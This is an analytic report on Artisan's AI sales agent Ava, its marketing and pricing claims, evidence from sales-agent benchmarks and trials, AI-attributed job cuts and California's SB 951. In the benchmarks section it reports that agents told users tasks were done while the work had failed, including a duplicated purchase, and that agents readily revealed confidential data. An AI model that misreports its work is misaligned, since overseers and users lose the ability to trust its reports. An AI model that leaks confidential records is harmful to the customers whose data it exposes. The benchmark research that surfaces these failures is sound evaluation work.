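Low response rates also limit how fast Ava can learn. Artisan advertises that Ava tests subject lines, openers, send times and several other elements at the same time and automatically promotes the winners. But by the standard formula (95% confidence, 80% power), telling a 1% response rate from a 1.5% one takes roughly 7,700 people for each version, so a customer reaching 9,000 people a month can't properly test even one change in a month. Ava could get around this by pooling results across customers or by counting opened emails instead of replies, though opening an email is a weak sign that someone will buy.

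### "No human input" and 96% cheaper

Artisan promised in its early marketing that its AI employees would work with no human input and cost 96% less than a person in the same job. Its later statements undercut the promise of no human input, and the 96% figure holds only under generous assumptions.

When Ava launched in 2024, the feature that answered replies was still in beta, and customers had to review every email for the first weeks. In April 2025 Carmichael-Jack wrote that Ava now wrote and sent messages "without human input" and booked meetings "all automatically". But in his May 2026 post about Ava 2.0, he said that in the first version "a human still reviewed every reply, booked every meeting" and managed the campaign's performance. If his later account is right, and he had every reason to know, the 2025 claim about booking was false, though the claim about writing and sending may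 have been true.

Ava 2.0 comes much closer to working without people, and could fairly be described as needing little human input after setup. According to MarketBetter, a rival vendor, Artisan claims that more than 90% of customers now run Ava fully autonomously. These customers still decide whom to target, what the campaign is for and what Ava may say. Artisan also assigns a strategist to run the rollout for large accounts.

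Artisan doesn't seem to have published the calculation behind the 96% cost saving, but it is easy to reconstruct one. Bennaceur's (2026) Fortune article, *My industry wants you to gut your sales team*, quotes a vendor's advertisement that reads "Replace your $90k SDR with our AI Sales Agent". (An SDR, or sales development representative, does much the same job as a BDR.) Ninety-six percent off $90,000 leaves $3,600 a year, or $300 a month. A software directory's *Ava 2.0 Review* lists plans from $250 a month in mid-2026, so the claim holds on those numbers.

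It would not have been true earlier. MarketBetter reports that Artisan cut its prices tenfold in 2026, which implies a previous entry price of around $2,500 a month. That is $30,000 a year, 67% less than the $90,000 salary. The $250 plan may also no longer exist, since Carmichael-Jack's post now describes prices as "custom", and Dashly (2026), another directory, found no public price list in October. Ava 2.0 also charges by credits, so a customer that writes to 10,000 people a month may pay far more than the minimum.

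The comparison also leaves out the cost of the people who work with Ava. Suppose somebody on the same $90,000 salary spends five hours a week checking replies and adjusting campaigns. That adds about $940 a month, which cuts the saving to 84% at the $250 price and 54% at $2,500. Somebody also still has to make the phone calls, which the salary covers on the human side of the comparison.

Comparing Ava's price with a salary leaves out some points in Artisan's favor. A salary excludes office space, payroll taxes and the cost of recruiting and training a replacement when a BDR leaves after a year or so. Ava also works at night. A fair comparison would measure the cost of each good meeting, including the hours senior sellers waste on bad ones, but nobody has published that figure for Ava. In 2025, Artisan planned to try charging customers only for the responses Ava produced, which would at least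 have tied the price to a result.

### Tests of AI agents in sales

Outside evidence on AI agents in sales has improved a lot since 2025, though little of it concerns cold outreach.

The most discouraging results are from 2025. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 19 kinds of task in a simulated customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a company keeps its customers and deals. The best agents completed about 58% of the tasks when a single request contained everything they needed, and about 35% when they had to ask for missing details. In nine of the 20 failed runs that the researchers read from one of the strongest models, it had not collected all the information. The agents also almost never refused to reveal confidential data unless their instructions told them to refuse. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are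 a poor guide to what Ava can do today.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a newer benchmark also from Salesforce, was published on 2 December 2026. It tested 16 AI systems on 555 tasks, each a conversation with a simulated user. To pass, a system had to take the right actions, leave the records in the right state and tell the user the right thing, all in the same run. Success rates ranged from 64% to 84% overall and from 67% to 100% in the sales category, where GPT-5.6 Sol passed every task. But that category has only 18 tasks, so a single failure lowers a score by more than five percentage points.

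Their most useful finding for a company thinking of buying Ava is that an agent can tell the user the right thing while getting the work wrong. In 650 runs, the system's reply to the user passed but the work behind it failed. One agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice, and only a check of the final records caught it. The sales equivalent would be an agent that confirms a meeting but never puts it in the calendar. Salesforce sells AI agents too, so it has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to make agents look unreliable.

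Office tasks like these don't involve persuading anybody. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion with 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English, in which 15 language models tried to sell consumer goods or financial products to a simulated customer. In Chinese, the best models beat human salespeople with at least a year of experience. The researchers stress that these were typical sellers, not experts, but a BDR is a junior seller, so the comparison is roughly right. The model Doubao-1.5 scored 6.89 out of 10 in Chinese but only 5.48 in English. People who receive unsolicited sales emails are also seldom easy customers, and average scores fell from 6.79 with easy customers to 4.98 with hostile ones.

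*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence than studies of simulated customers because it reports randomized experiments with millions of real users on a large online retail platform. The effect of generative AI on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16.3% increase, depending on how much it added to what the company was already doing. If the same pattern holds for Ava, it should help most at a company with no outbound sales and least at one with a good team.

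The trial that looks most favorable to AI sellers also has the clearest conflict of interest. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested his own company's sales chatbot, Javo, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. On 20 of them, visitors were randomly offered either Javo or the site's human chat staff. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with Javo and 11.20% of those with a human went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo, 98% less than the $3.40 it cost with a person.

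That would make Artisan's 96% look modest, but there are reasons for caution. Tannenbaum reports no independent statistical review and didn't register the study in advance. He sets the tolerable shortfall at 10% in his plan and 7% in his results, though the result passes under either. His $0.06 covers running and monitoring the model, but not building it. Most importantly, Javo's visitors had already come to a shop and opened a chat window, while Ava writes to people who may never have heard of the seller. His auditors also found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of those from a general-purpose model. Those rates are 15 and 56 times the one in 10,000 that Artisan claims, though live chat is a different task from email.

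Whether people know they are dealing with a machine may matter more than any of this. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but telling customers in advance that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79%. Javo identified itself and still did well, so attitudes may have changed. Ava's emails come from a real salesperson's mailbox. Carmichael-Jack promises privacy notices for European recipients but doesn't mention any notice that software wrote the message.

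The study closest to cold calling, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), compared AI and human callers who phoned people about late loan payments, partly through a randomized experiment. The AI callers were substantially less effective. Bringing in humans after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. Debt collection resembles cold calling in that the caller must persuade a reluctant stranger to pay, but it isn't selling, and voice models have improved since the study.

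Good evidence also supports using AI as an assistant. Bennaceur, who runs a company that sells AI tools to sales teams, points to a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. BDRs are mostly beginners, so they might benefit similarly, but the study covered support, not sales.

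There is almost no data on how many customers cancel, which would settle many of these questions. AIM Research called cancellation rates for AI sales agents "high" in 2025 without giving a number. Carmichael-Jack conceded at the time that some customers "will just completely flop". Artisan stopped selling to whole industries, including offshore software agencies, and began offering contracts that let unhappy customers leave early. These changes were decent, but they also suggest that many customers had been unhappy. According to Dashly, Ava averaged 3.9 out of 5 across 122 reviews on the review site G2 in October 2026. Reviewers choose whether to post, so the rating is weak evidence of how many customers stayed.

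### The LinkedIn restriction

LinkedIn banned Artisan from its site on 19 December 2025, a date given by MarketBetter. LinkedIn objected to Artisan's use of the LinkedIn name on its own website and raised concerns about data brokers that had used software to copy LinkedIn's pages. Artisan made changes, and LinkedIn let it back in after about two weeks of talks.

The complaint about brokers is more serious for a product like Ava than the complaint about the name, which was an ordinary trademark dispute that Artisan could fix by editing a web page. Much of the available information about who works where comes from LinkedIn profiles, which people update themselves when they change jobs. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids scraping and unauthorized automation, and LinkedIn sues to enforce it. *LinkedIn's B2B Data Crackdown* (Rahn, 2026) lists a 2022 injunction against the data company hiQ and a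 lawsuit against another, Proxycurl, that ended in July 2025.

Rahn calls this kind of dependence "rented access". If a platform cuts off a supplier, the supplier's database keeps working but slowly goes out of date, and Ava starts sending people congratulations on jobs they have left. Artisan draws on more than 22 sources, which protects it against losing any one of them, unless several got their data from LinkedIn. Using so many sources also makes it harder for a customer to find out where a particular phone number came from.

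Rahn's employer, LeadGenius, sells custom-made contact data and so profits from this worry. Its *Artisan Isn't a Warning. It's a Preview* warned that sales reps could lose a tool "overnight". Artisan was back within weeks, and nothing public shows that its customers' email campaigns suffered in the meantime. Still, LinkedIn shut out a well-funded company just before Christmas, and Artisan's only real option was to comply.

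### Whether AI can legally make cold calls

Carmichael-Jack gives a legal reason as well as a philosophical one for leaving phone calls to people: "legally, AI can't cold call people at all." In the United States, this is mostly right in practice but overstates the law.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declared that this includes AI-generated voices. A company therefore needs a person's consent before an AI voice calls their mobile or home phone, and FCC rules require that consent in writing for sales calls. People who get cold calls haven't given that consent. Anyone called illegally can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, so 10,000 illegal calls could cost a company at least $5 million.

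But the consent rule doesn't cover ordinary business landlines, so an AI voice can call an office switchboard without breaking it, though the caller must still identify itself and some states have stricter laws. An AI may also call people who have agreed in writing, for example on a web form, but those aren't cold calls. The FCC's reading isn't necessarily final, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act.

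Artisan's own marketing is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law bans AI sales calls. In a July 2026 comparison of AI sales agents, Artisan says that one rival, 11x, has an agent that works by phone and text message, and that another, Alta, has "AI calling". Both may call only people who have consented, but it would be strange for Artisan to list these features without comment if the law banned AI sales calls altogether. Ava can legally choose whom to call and prepare the notes, as long as a human does the talking.

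### Aaron and Aria

In April 2025 Carmichael-Jack announced two more agents for later that year. Aaron would answer and sort inquiries from potential customers. Aria, a meeting assistant, would handle scheduling, reminders and summaries after calls.

Aaron's job has hardly changed. Aaron talks to visitors on a customer's website, which is close to what Javo did in Tannenbaum's trial, so there is better evidence that AI can do Aaron's job than that it can do Ava's. But that evidence comes from a different product, and Artisan has published no comparable results for Aaron.

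Artisan's Y Combinator profile now calls Aria an "AI account executive" that handles objections as well as giving demonstrations. An account executive is the senior seller a BDR books meetings for. In his essay on the slogan, Carmichael-Jack lists discovery calls, deal strategy and relationship building as the human work that Ava frees account executives to do. Product demonstrations are also part of selling to a person in real time, and Artisan now offers to automate them. His Ava 2.0 post doesn't mention Aaron or Aria, and Artisan has named no customer that uses either.

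## Job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 and 2026

The plane flew during the five months from March to July 2026 in which American employers blamed AI for more job cuts than any other cause. They blamed it for about one in 22 announced cuts in 2025 and one in four by April 2026. These figures come from what employers tell staff, investors and state governments, which is weak evidence that software now does the work of the people who left.

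### Pinterest, Block, Snap and Salesforce

IBTimes UK cited four employers as evidence that AI job cuts were "no longer hypothetical" when the banner appeared. The employers said quite different things about AI, and one of the cuts happened earlier than the article suggests.

Pinterest told the Securities and Exchange Commission in January 2026 that it would cut up to 15% of its workforce, or roughly 700 people. It planned to spend the money it saved on different people in "AI-focused roles and teams", and did not claim that AI could do the jobs it was cutting. The filing also listed other aims, including reducing office space and changing how Pinterest sold advertising.

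Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, went much further in February 2026, cutting more than 4,000 jobs, over 40% of its staff. In a letter to shareholders, co-founder Jack Dorsey argued that AI tools had changed "what it means to build and run a company". He also said that the business was strong, which would rule out the most common reason for a large layoff. But Block had more than tripled its staff in four years, from about 3,800 at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, and may well have had too many people regardless of AI. When Block cut about 930 jobs in March 2025, Dorsey told staff that the aim was not to replace people with AI. He may have been sincere both times, because AI tools for programmers improved greatly in the eleven months between the two layoffs.

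Snap, which makes Snapchat, announced in mid-April that it would cut about 1,000 full-time employees, or 16% of its full-time staff. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told staff that advances in AI would let teams do less repetitive work and move faster. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, groups Snap with Block and the software company Atlassian as firms that made large cuts because of AI. Snap also had an older reason to save money, because it had lost money in every full year since going public in 2017.

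IBTimes UK lists the Salesforce cut among the events of 2026, but it happened in 2025. Around the start of September 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast that he had reduced the customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Particle.news' *Report Tallies 55,000 U.S. Job Cuts Attributed to AI in 2025*, a news summary, also places the cut in 2025. Salesforce had therefore made it about eight months before the banner flight.

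Salesforce did not lay off 4,000 people in the ordinary sense either. The company said its AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, and that it had stopped refilling vacant support jobs and moved hundreds of staff to other work, including sales. This is the most specific of the four claims because Salesforce named a task that AI was already doing. It is also an advertisement, since Salesforce sells the agents Benioff credited. In December 2024, he had announced that the company would hire about 2,000 people to sell them.

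Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, had warned in January that companies blame AI in the headline and then write that they *expect* AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he told Fortune (2026). Block's letter fits his description better than Salesforce's statement does.

### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts

Most news stories about AI layoffs in the United States use figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that American employers have announced. Its researchers work from public statements and government filings, according to the trade site HR Dive. They sort the cuts by the reason the employer gave, such as closing, restructuring or bankruptcy, and since 2023 AI has been one of the categories.

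If an insurer announces that it will cut 500 claims clerks over two years because of AI automation, Challenger adds 500 to that month's AI total. Challenger does not check whether software can process the claims or whether the clerks have gone two years later. CME Group, a futures exchange company, warns that announced cuts can include unfilled openings, can take months and may never happen.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 job cuts attributed to AI in 2025, 4.5% of the 1,206,374 that employers announced. DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, accounted for 293,753, and market and economic conditions for 253,206. The report lists another 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". Counting all of them as AI cuts would raise AI's share to 6.2%.

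HR Dive reported that in the first half of 2025, employers attributed about 20,000 job cuts to technological updates and only 75 explicitly to AI. The full-year total for technological updates was barely higher, so employers had almost stopped giving that reason by the second half, when nearly all of the year's AI-attributed cuts appeared. Some of the increase in AI-attributed cuts probably came from employers using a new label for the same reason, but most of it did not, since the AI total was well over twice the total for technological updates.

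| Month of 2026 | AI-attributed job cuts |
|---|---|
| January | 7,624 |
| February and March | 20,021 |
| April | 21,490 |
| May | 38,579 |
| June | 14,029 |
| July | 10,970 |
| August | 3,462 |
| September | 3,961 |
| October | 1,265 |
| November | 20,992 |
| Total to November | 142,393 |

The figures for February, March, June and September are differences between successive running totals. In April, the month of the flight, AI was the leading reason for job cuts, accounting for 26% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). The peak came in May, when employers attributed 38,579 of 97,006 cuts, or 40%, to AI (CME Group, 2026). AI still led in July, with 33% (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report July 2026*, 2026), but dropped to fourth place by August (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report August 2026*, 2026). The trend is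 hard to extrapolate because the number of cuts attributed to AI fell by more than 90% between May and August, then rose sixteenfold between October and November. The summer drop does not mean that AI became that much less capable, since a few large announcements can determine whether a month's figure is high or low.

Procter & Gamble, the maker of Tide and Pampers, gave AI as one reason for a plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 job cuts in consumer products in November and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. Neither source gives the company's share, but the two totals are so large and so close that it probably accounts for most of both. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI,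 Procter & Gamble could account for well over half of November's AI-attributed cuts, and some of the people in those jobs will still be working in 2029.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, pointed out that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology firms, were now citing AI for job cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate named AI as a factor in its own cuts.

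In the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI, about 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same period of 2025. AI's share rose partly because total announced cuts fell 41%, to 692,510, from a 2025 figure swollen by federal layoffs. The same number of AI-attributed cuts would have been 12% of the 2025 total. They are also few compared with ordinary turnover. American employers normally lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people *a month*, nearly all without an announcement that would reach Challenger.

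### Why the count can be too high or too low

Employers can present layoffs as progress rather than a sign of trouble by attributing them to AI, a practice critics call "AI washing". In a report that Fortune (2026) quotes, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics said it suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause was something like past overhiring. Commenting on January's figures in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report*, Andy Challenger said it was difficult to tell how much AI was contributing, and that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it."

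In 2025 employers blamed AI for almost 55,000 job cuts and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, though new tariffs had raised costs across much of the economy. Economists found that hard to believe, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. An employer that blames AI sounds modern, while one that blames tariffs is admitting that its costs are out of control and criticizing the president's policy.

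Companies made other cuts to pay for AI, without AI replacing anybody. Andy Challenger said of April's technology layoffs that, whether or not AI was taking over individual jobs, it was taking "the money for those roles". CBS News (2026) reported that some tech firms were moving spending from labor to AI. A recruiter laid off so that the company can rent more computing power has, in a sense, lost the job because of AI, but no software is doing the recruiting. Challenger's count treats this case and the Salesforce case alike, although they have very different implications for other workers. A company can move money back to hiring, but it is unlikely to return a task to people once software does it well.

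The count can also be too low. Some employers describe AI-related cuts as restructuring to avoid frightening the remaining staff or angering customers. Others shrink by not replacing people who leave, so they never announce any cuts.

Artisan wants to automate the work of BDRs, who stay in the job about 14 months by Carmichael-Jack's estimate. At that rate, a company with 20 BDRs must hire about 17 a year to keep the team the same size. If it buys an AI agent and stops hiring, those 17 openings a year disappear, but nobody loses a job and Challenger counts no job cuts. A company could therefore follow the banner's advice to stop hiring humans without adding to the statistics that news stories used to explain the banner.

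### What studies of employment have found

Economists have tried to get around these problems by studying payroll records. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then tracked employment by age in each group from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to mid-2025.

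Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to people of the same age in the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same highly exposed occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole company equally, such as a bad year for sales. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, with little sign of it where they use AI to help them do the tasks. This pattern fits AI as the cause better than a general slump in hiring.

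Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion from online résumés and job advertisements at about 285,000 American firms. They treated a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build it into the firm's operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the fall came from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more of them. If they are right, Challenger's count misses the main way AI has been reducing entry-level work.

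Other researchers found very little effect from AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than about 1% on either. At Yale's Budget Lab, Martha Gimbel and colleagues compared how much the mix of American jobs had shifted since ChatGPT appeared with the shifts over the same number of months after computers and then the internet spread through offices. The mix had changed only slightly faster than in those periods, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT.

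These findings conflict less than they seem to. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workforce and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall in that group's employment removes about 0.2% of all jobs. That is far too little to see in the national mix of occupations, but it would be very noticeable to someone leaving college. A loss among the youngest workers would also be hard to see in averages over all ages, like the Danish ones. The Danish study also began with people who already had jobs, so it was poorly suited to detecting people whom firms never hired.

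Timing is a more serious problem for the American studies. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies ended a hiring boom at almost the same time as ChatGPT's release. The Stanford economists still found the decline after excluding technology firms, which makes these other causes less likely but does not rule them out, because a company under pressure may cut junior programmers before junior accountants for reasons unrelated to AI.

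All of this data stops in 2025, before the surge in AI-attributed cuts and before the much more capable agents of 2026. Economists at Anthropic, which sells AI, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen noticeably among the workers most exposed to AI. They found tentative signs that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations less often. In October, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics company Lightcast, said of mass replacement, "We are not seeing that in the labor data" (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). In early December, CFi.CN summarized the research as showing that AI had not caused mass unemployment, but that large companies using it had cut relatively more staff and that people early in their careers had been affected most.

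The national figures for November do not change that picture. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), yet unemployment fell to 4%. The margin of error on a monthly change in payrolls is more than 100,000, so employers could easily have added jobs. High costs are also a plausible cause of any weakness. Inflation had risen to 3.8% by October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and market and economic conditions were the top reason for November's announced cuts, ahead of AI.

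On this evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, but it is unlikely to have much reduced total employment by late 2026. Magrini is right about mass replacement, but a real loss of entry-level jobs would fall short of that.

Evidence about sales jobs is thin. Microsoft researchers who analyzed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot in 2025 ranked sales representatives of services and telemarketers among the occupations whose tasks overlap most with what people use AI for. This overlap doesn't establish that jobs were lost, and can equally mean that salespeople have a good new tool. Official US statistics also have no separate category for BDRs, so studies that rely on them mix BDRs with experienced sellers, who may well gain from AI while beginners lose. Salesforce reduced its support staff and hired salespeople, but this is little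 evidence of how AI affects junior sales jobs.

### Opinion polls about AI and jobs

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025 found that 71% were concerned AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". IBTimes UK used this number in its story about the flight, but in the last paragraph described the group as the "71% of Americans who already fear what AI means for their careers". The poll question was about job losses in general, so a retired person or someone with a secure job could easily be concerned without fearing for their own career.

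In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. But only 30% of Americans with jobs were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% over the same period.

The dates of the polls also affect how well they support the claim that San Francisco had stopped laughing. Reuters and Ipsos did their poll eight months before the flight, and before the Pinterest, Block and Snap cuts, so it can't show that those cuts changed anybody's mind. Quinnipiac asked the same question in two polls, and the results support the idea that the public had grown more worried by the spring of 2026. But those polls were national and may not reflect opinion in San Francisco, where an unusual number of people build AI for a living.

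Polls about AI in general are a poor substitute for asking either question. People can dislike AI because of its electricity use, its effect on children or its mistakes without having a view about employment. People who like using a chatbot may still expect a nephew to lose his first job to it.

### California's SB 951

California's legislature took up the problem in 2026. Existing state law required an employer with a site of 75 or more people to give 60 days' written notice before laying off 50 or more of them within 30 days. The notice went to the workers, the state's Employment Development Department and local officials, but the employer did not have to say whether AI was the reason for the layoffs.

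State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 951 to change that. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, her original bill would have required 90 days' notice of layoffs due to AI or automation, 30 more than the ordinary rule. It would also have covered much smaller layoffs, starting at 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Ogletree, another law firm, reported that at companies with more than 100 employees, affected workers would have had the first chance to bid for other open positions, and the employer could not have dismissed them without reasonable cause during the notice period. The firm also reported that employers that broke the rules would have owed back pay and up to $500 a day in penalties.

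The bill would also have required employers to notify the state of a "technological cessation in hiring", which means permanently ending recruitment for an occupation because of AI or other automation.

The case for the bill, according to the California Assembly's committee analysis, was that employers were increasingly citing AI for workforce reductions while the law gave the state no way to identify those cases. In an analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026), an attorney discussed the bill together with an executive order on the same subject and thought both raised the broader question of whether existing worker-protection laws were adequate for such changes. The bill would help workers more directly by giving them an extra month on the payroll to look for work. A claims clerk who learned that software had taken over claims processing would also know not to apply for the same job elsewhere.

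Employers had practical grounds to object. Most layoffs have several causes, and a company would have faced penalties over a judgment about which one mattered. If blaming AI brought longer notice and more obligations, companies would have had good reason to blame something else, and the state would have learned less. A permanent end to hiring is also hard to date, because a manager who leaves a vacancy open in March may not know until the following year that nobody will ever fill it.

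CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) records successive amendments that removed most of what would have cost employers money. They cut the 90 days to 60 and removed both the right to bid for other jobs and the protection from dismissal. For a time the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI, a definition that also appears in an analysis from the California Legislature and that almost no real layoff would have met. The hiring notice, with a $500 daily penalty, stayed in the bill until a late stage and was then reduced to a study.

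On 31 August the Assembly passed the bill by 56 votes to 15, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 10. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) can mislead readers because its summary describes the 90-day version, while the text below it is the 60-day law.

The law as signed requires employers to include more information in layoff notices but does not lengthen the notice period. When AI or other automation has caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must also give the number of jobs, their occupations and locations, the functions the technology will take over, and the type of system involved. The Employment Development Department will publish summaries of the notices and a statewide total every quarter. Most California laws take effect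 on 1 January of the following year, so the first labeled notices should appear in 2027.

Those totals will provide a check on Challenger's. A company can easily tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, but a formal notice to the state requires it to name the system and the work it does. New York has tried a milder version, adding a question about AI and automation to its layoff notices in March 2025. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that no company had yet answered yes. Over the same period, employers nationally attributed tens of thousands of cuts to AI. Some companies filing in New York may have been avoiding embarrassment. California employers could also leave AI out of their notices, particularly as SB 951 adds no separate penalty for omitting the label.

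The old size limits also remain. A company that replaces 20 BDRs with software will not have to tell the state, whether it dismisses them all at once or lets them leave gradually over a year. The department must send the legislature a report on AI and hiring, including jobs that companies stop filling, by 1 January 2028. The report may recommend a public notice requirement like the one legislators removed from the bill.

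## How Artisan explained, softened and retired the slogan in 2026

Artisan was already printing its slogan with a footnote when the plane flew over San Francisco. Over the next four months, it published a long defense of the slogan, ran a harsher ad in the New York subway, then dropped the slogan and advertised for a human business development representative. Carmichael-Jack maintains that Artisan was right both to use the slogan and to retire it.

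### The asterisks

On the newer billboards, "Stop Hiring Humans" had an asterisk that led to "For Work They Hate" or "To Write Cold Emails". IBTimes UK described these billboards in its article on the flight without saying when they went up, but they were up before the end of April 2026.

"To Write Cold Emails" was an improvement because, unlike most of Artisan's earlier lines, it gave passers-by a rough idea of what the product did. "For Work They Hate" is less convincing. Many people who hate their jobs need the pay, and the ad is aimed at employers, who would decide which jobs count as hated.

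John Aziz, a data scientist, called the revised campaign "maybe the worst corporate messaging I've ever seen". IBTimes UK doesn't give his reasons, but some are easy to think of. The footnotes spoiled the joke but kept the insult, and they showed people who had been angry that the company knew the words needed an excuse. Footnotes in ads also tend to be small, so they could easily be illegible in a photo taken from across the street.

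According to the same article, the asterisked versions had "replaced" the blunt one. But it opens with a plane towing the blunt version, so Artisan was evidently still using it.

### "Fire Steve. Hire Ava."

On or around 7 May, an Artisan ad in the New York subway read "Fire Steve. Hire Ava." A few days earlier, Carmichael-Jack had published his essay arguing that the slogan was about a kind of work, not people in general.

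Steve seems to be nobody in particular, but he is a person, and in the ad Artisan tells his boss to dismiss him. The old slogan didn't go that far, since a company can stop hiring without dismissing anybody. The ad also doesn't specify which of Steve's tasks Ava would take over, so the essay's distinction between tasks and people doesn't help here.

The current version of the essay contains the sentence "Customers don't fire their BDRs and install Ava." If Carmichael-Jack wrote that in May, Artisan's subway ad contradicted it within a week. If he added it when he revised the essay in August, he may partly have been replying to people who had seen the ad. Subway ads usually take weeks to book and print, so Artisan had probably approved this one before the essay came out. The company seems to have been willing to give commuters and its blog readers different messages.

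### KC Green and the "This Is Fine" dog

Another of Artisan's ads that spring led to a dispute with the cartoonist KC Green. In 2013 Green drew a strip for his comic *Gunshow* in which a dog called Question Hound drinks coffee in a burning room and says "This is fine." Two of its panels became a popular meme about ignoring disaster. ContentGrip's *This is fine artist KC Green reaches agreement with AI startup Artisan* describes bus and subway ads with a recognizable version of the dog, sitting in flames and saying "My pipeline is on fire." (A pipeline is a sales team's stock of possible deals.) The ads also said "Hire Ava the AI BDR" next to the dog.

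According to Carroll's *The Artist Who Created the “This Is Fine” Dog Is Furious*, the dispute began when the writer Daniel Radosh posted a photo of the subway ad on Bluesky and doubted that Green had approved it. Green confirmed that he hadn't agreed to anything, wrote that the drawing had "been stolen like AI steals", and asked people to vandalize the ad if they saw it. *AI Startup Accused of Stealing Artist's Work for Ad Campaign* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, is dated 3 May. Artisan's website gives the same date for Carmichael-Jack's essay, which argues that people should do "the work that needs a human".

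The OECD's AI-written summary describes Green as seeking legal action. At first, according to his post, he had only "emailed someone" and didn't expect much of a response. It is also debatable whether this was an AI incident. Green compared Artisan's copying to what AI does, which is different from claiming that software drew the dog, and a human designer could easily have made the copy.

Carroll thought Green had a "slam-dunk" case, and that is probably right on the question of copying. American courts allow some parody that comments on the work it borrows, but Artisan's ad made no comment on Green's comic and used the dog to sell software. The fame of the image doesn't change who owns it. Still, a strong case can take years, and an American artist generally has to register a work with the Copyright Office before suing over it. Green was frustrated at the thought of spending time in court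 instead of making comics.

The two sides settled late in May. ContentGrip reports that, as part of the agreement, Artisan took down the ads with Green's character in New York and San Francisco, and Green took down his original post. Green's complaint about one drawing got ads removed within a month, whereas Londoners' complaints about Artisan's posters in 2025 had failed because advertising rules allow a company to be rude.

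### What the essay said in May and what Artisan added in August

Carmichael-Jack revised the essay when he retired the slogan, so some sentences now online may not date from May. Two early reports help separate the versions. IBTimes UK quoted several lines in May, and Feedbagel's *Artisan's "Stop Hiring Humans" billboard* summarized the essay before the revision.

| Part of the essay | When it was written | Evidence |
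|---|---|---|
| The slogan concerns a category of work | May | IBTimes UK and Feedbagel both quote it |
| People should be free for creative work and relationships | May | Feedbagel summarizes it |
| Artisan has built a dialer for human callers | Probably after 3 May | The dialer came out with Ava 2.0 on 26 May |
| The slogan is retired and Artisan is hiring a human BDR | August | The essay gives the month |
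| Customers' sales teams grow | Unknown | Neither early report mentions it |
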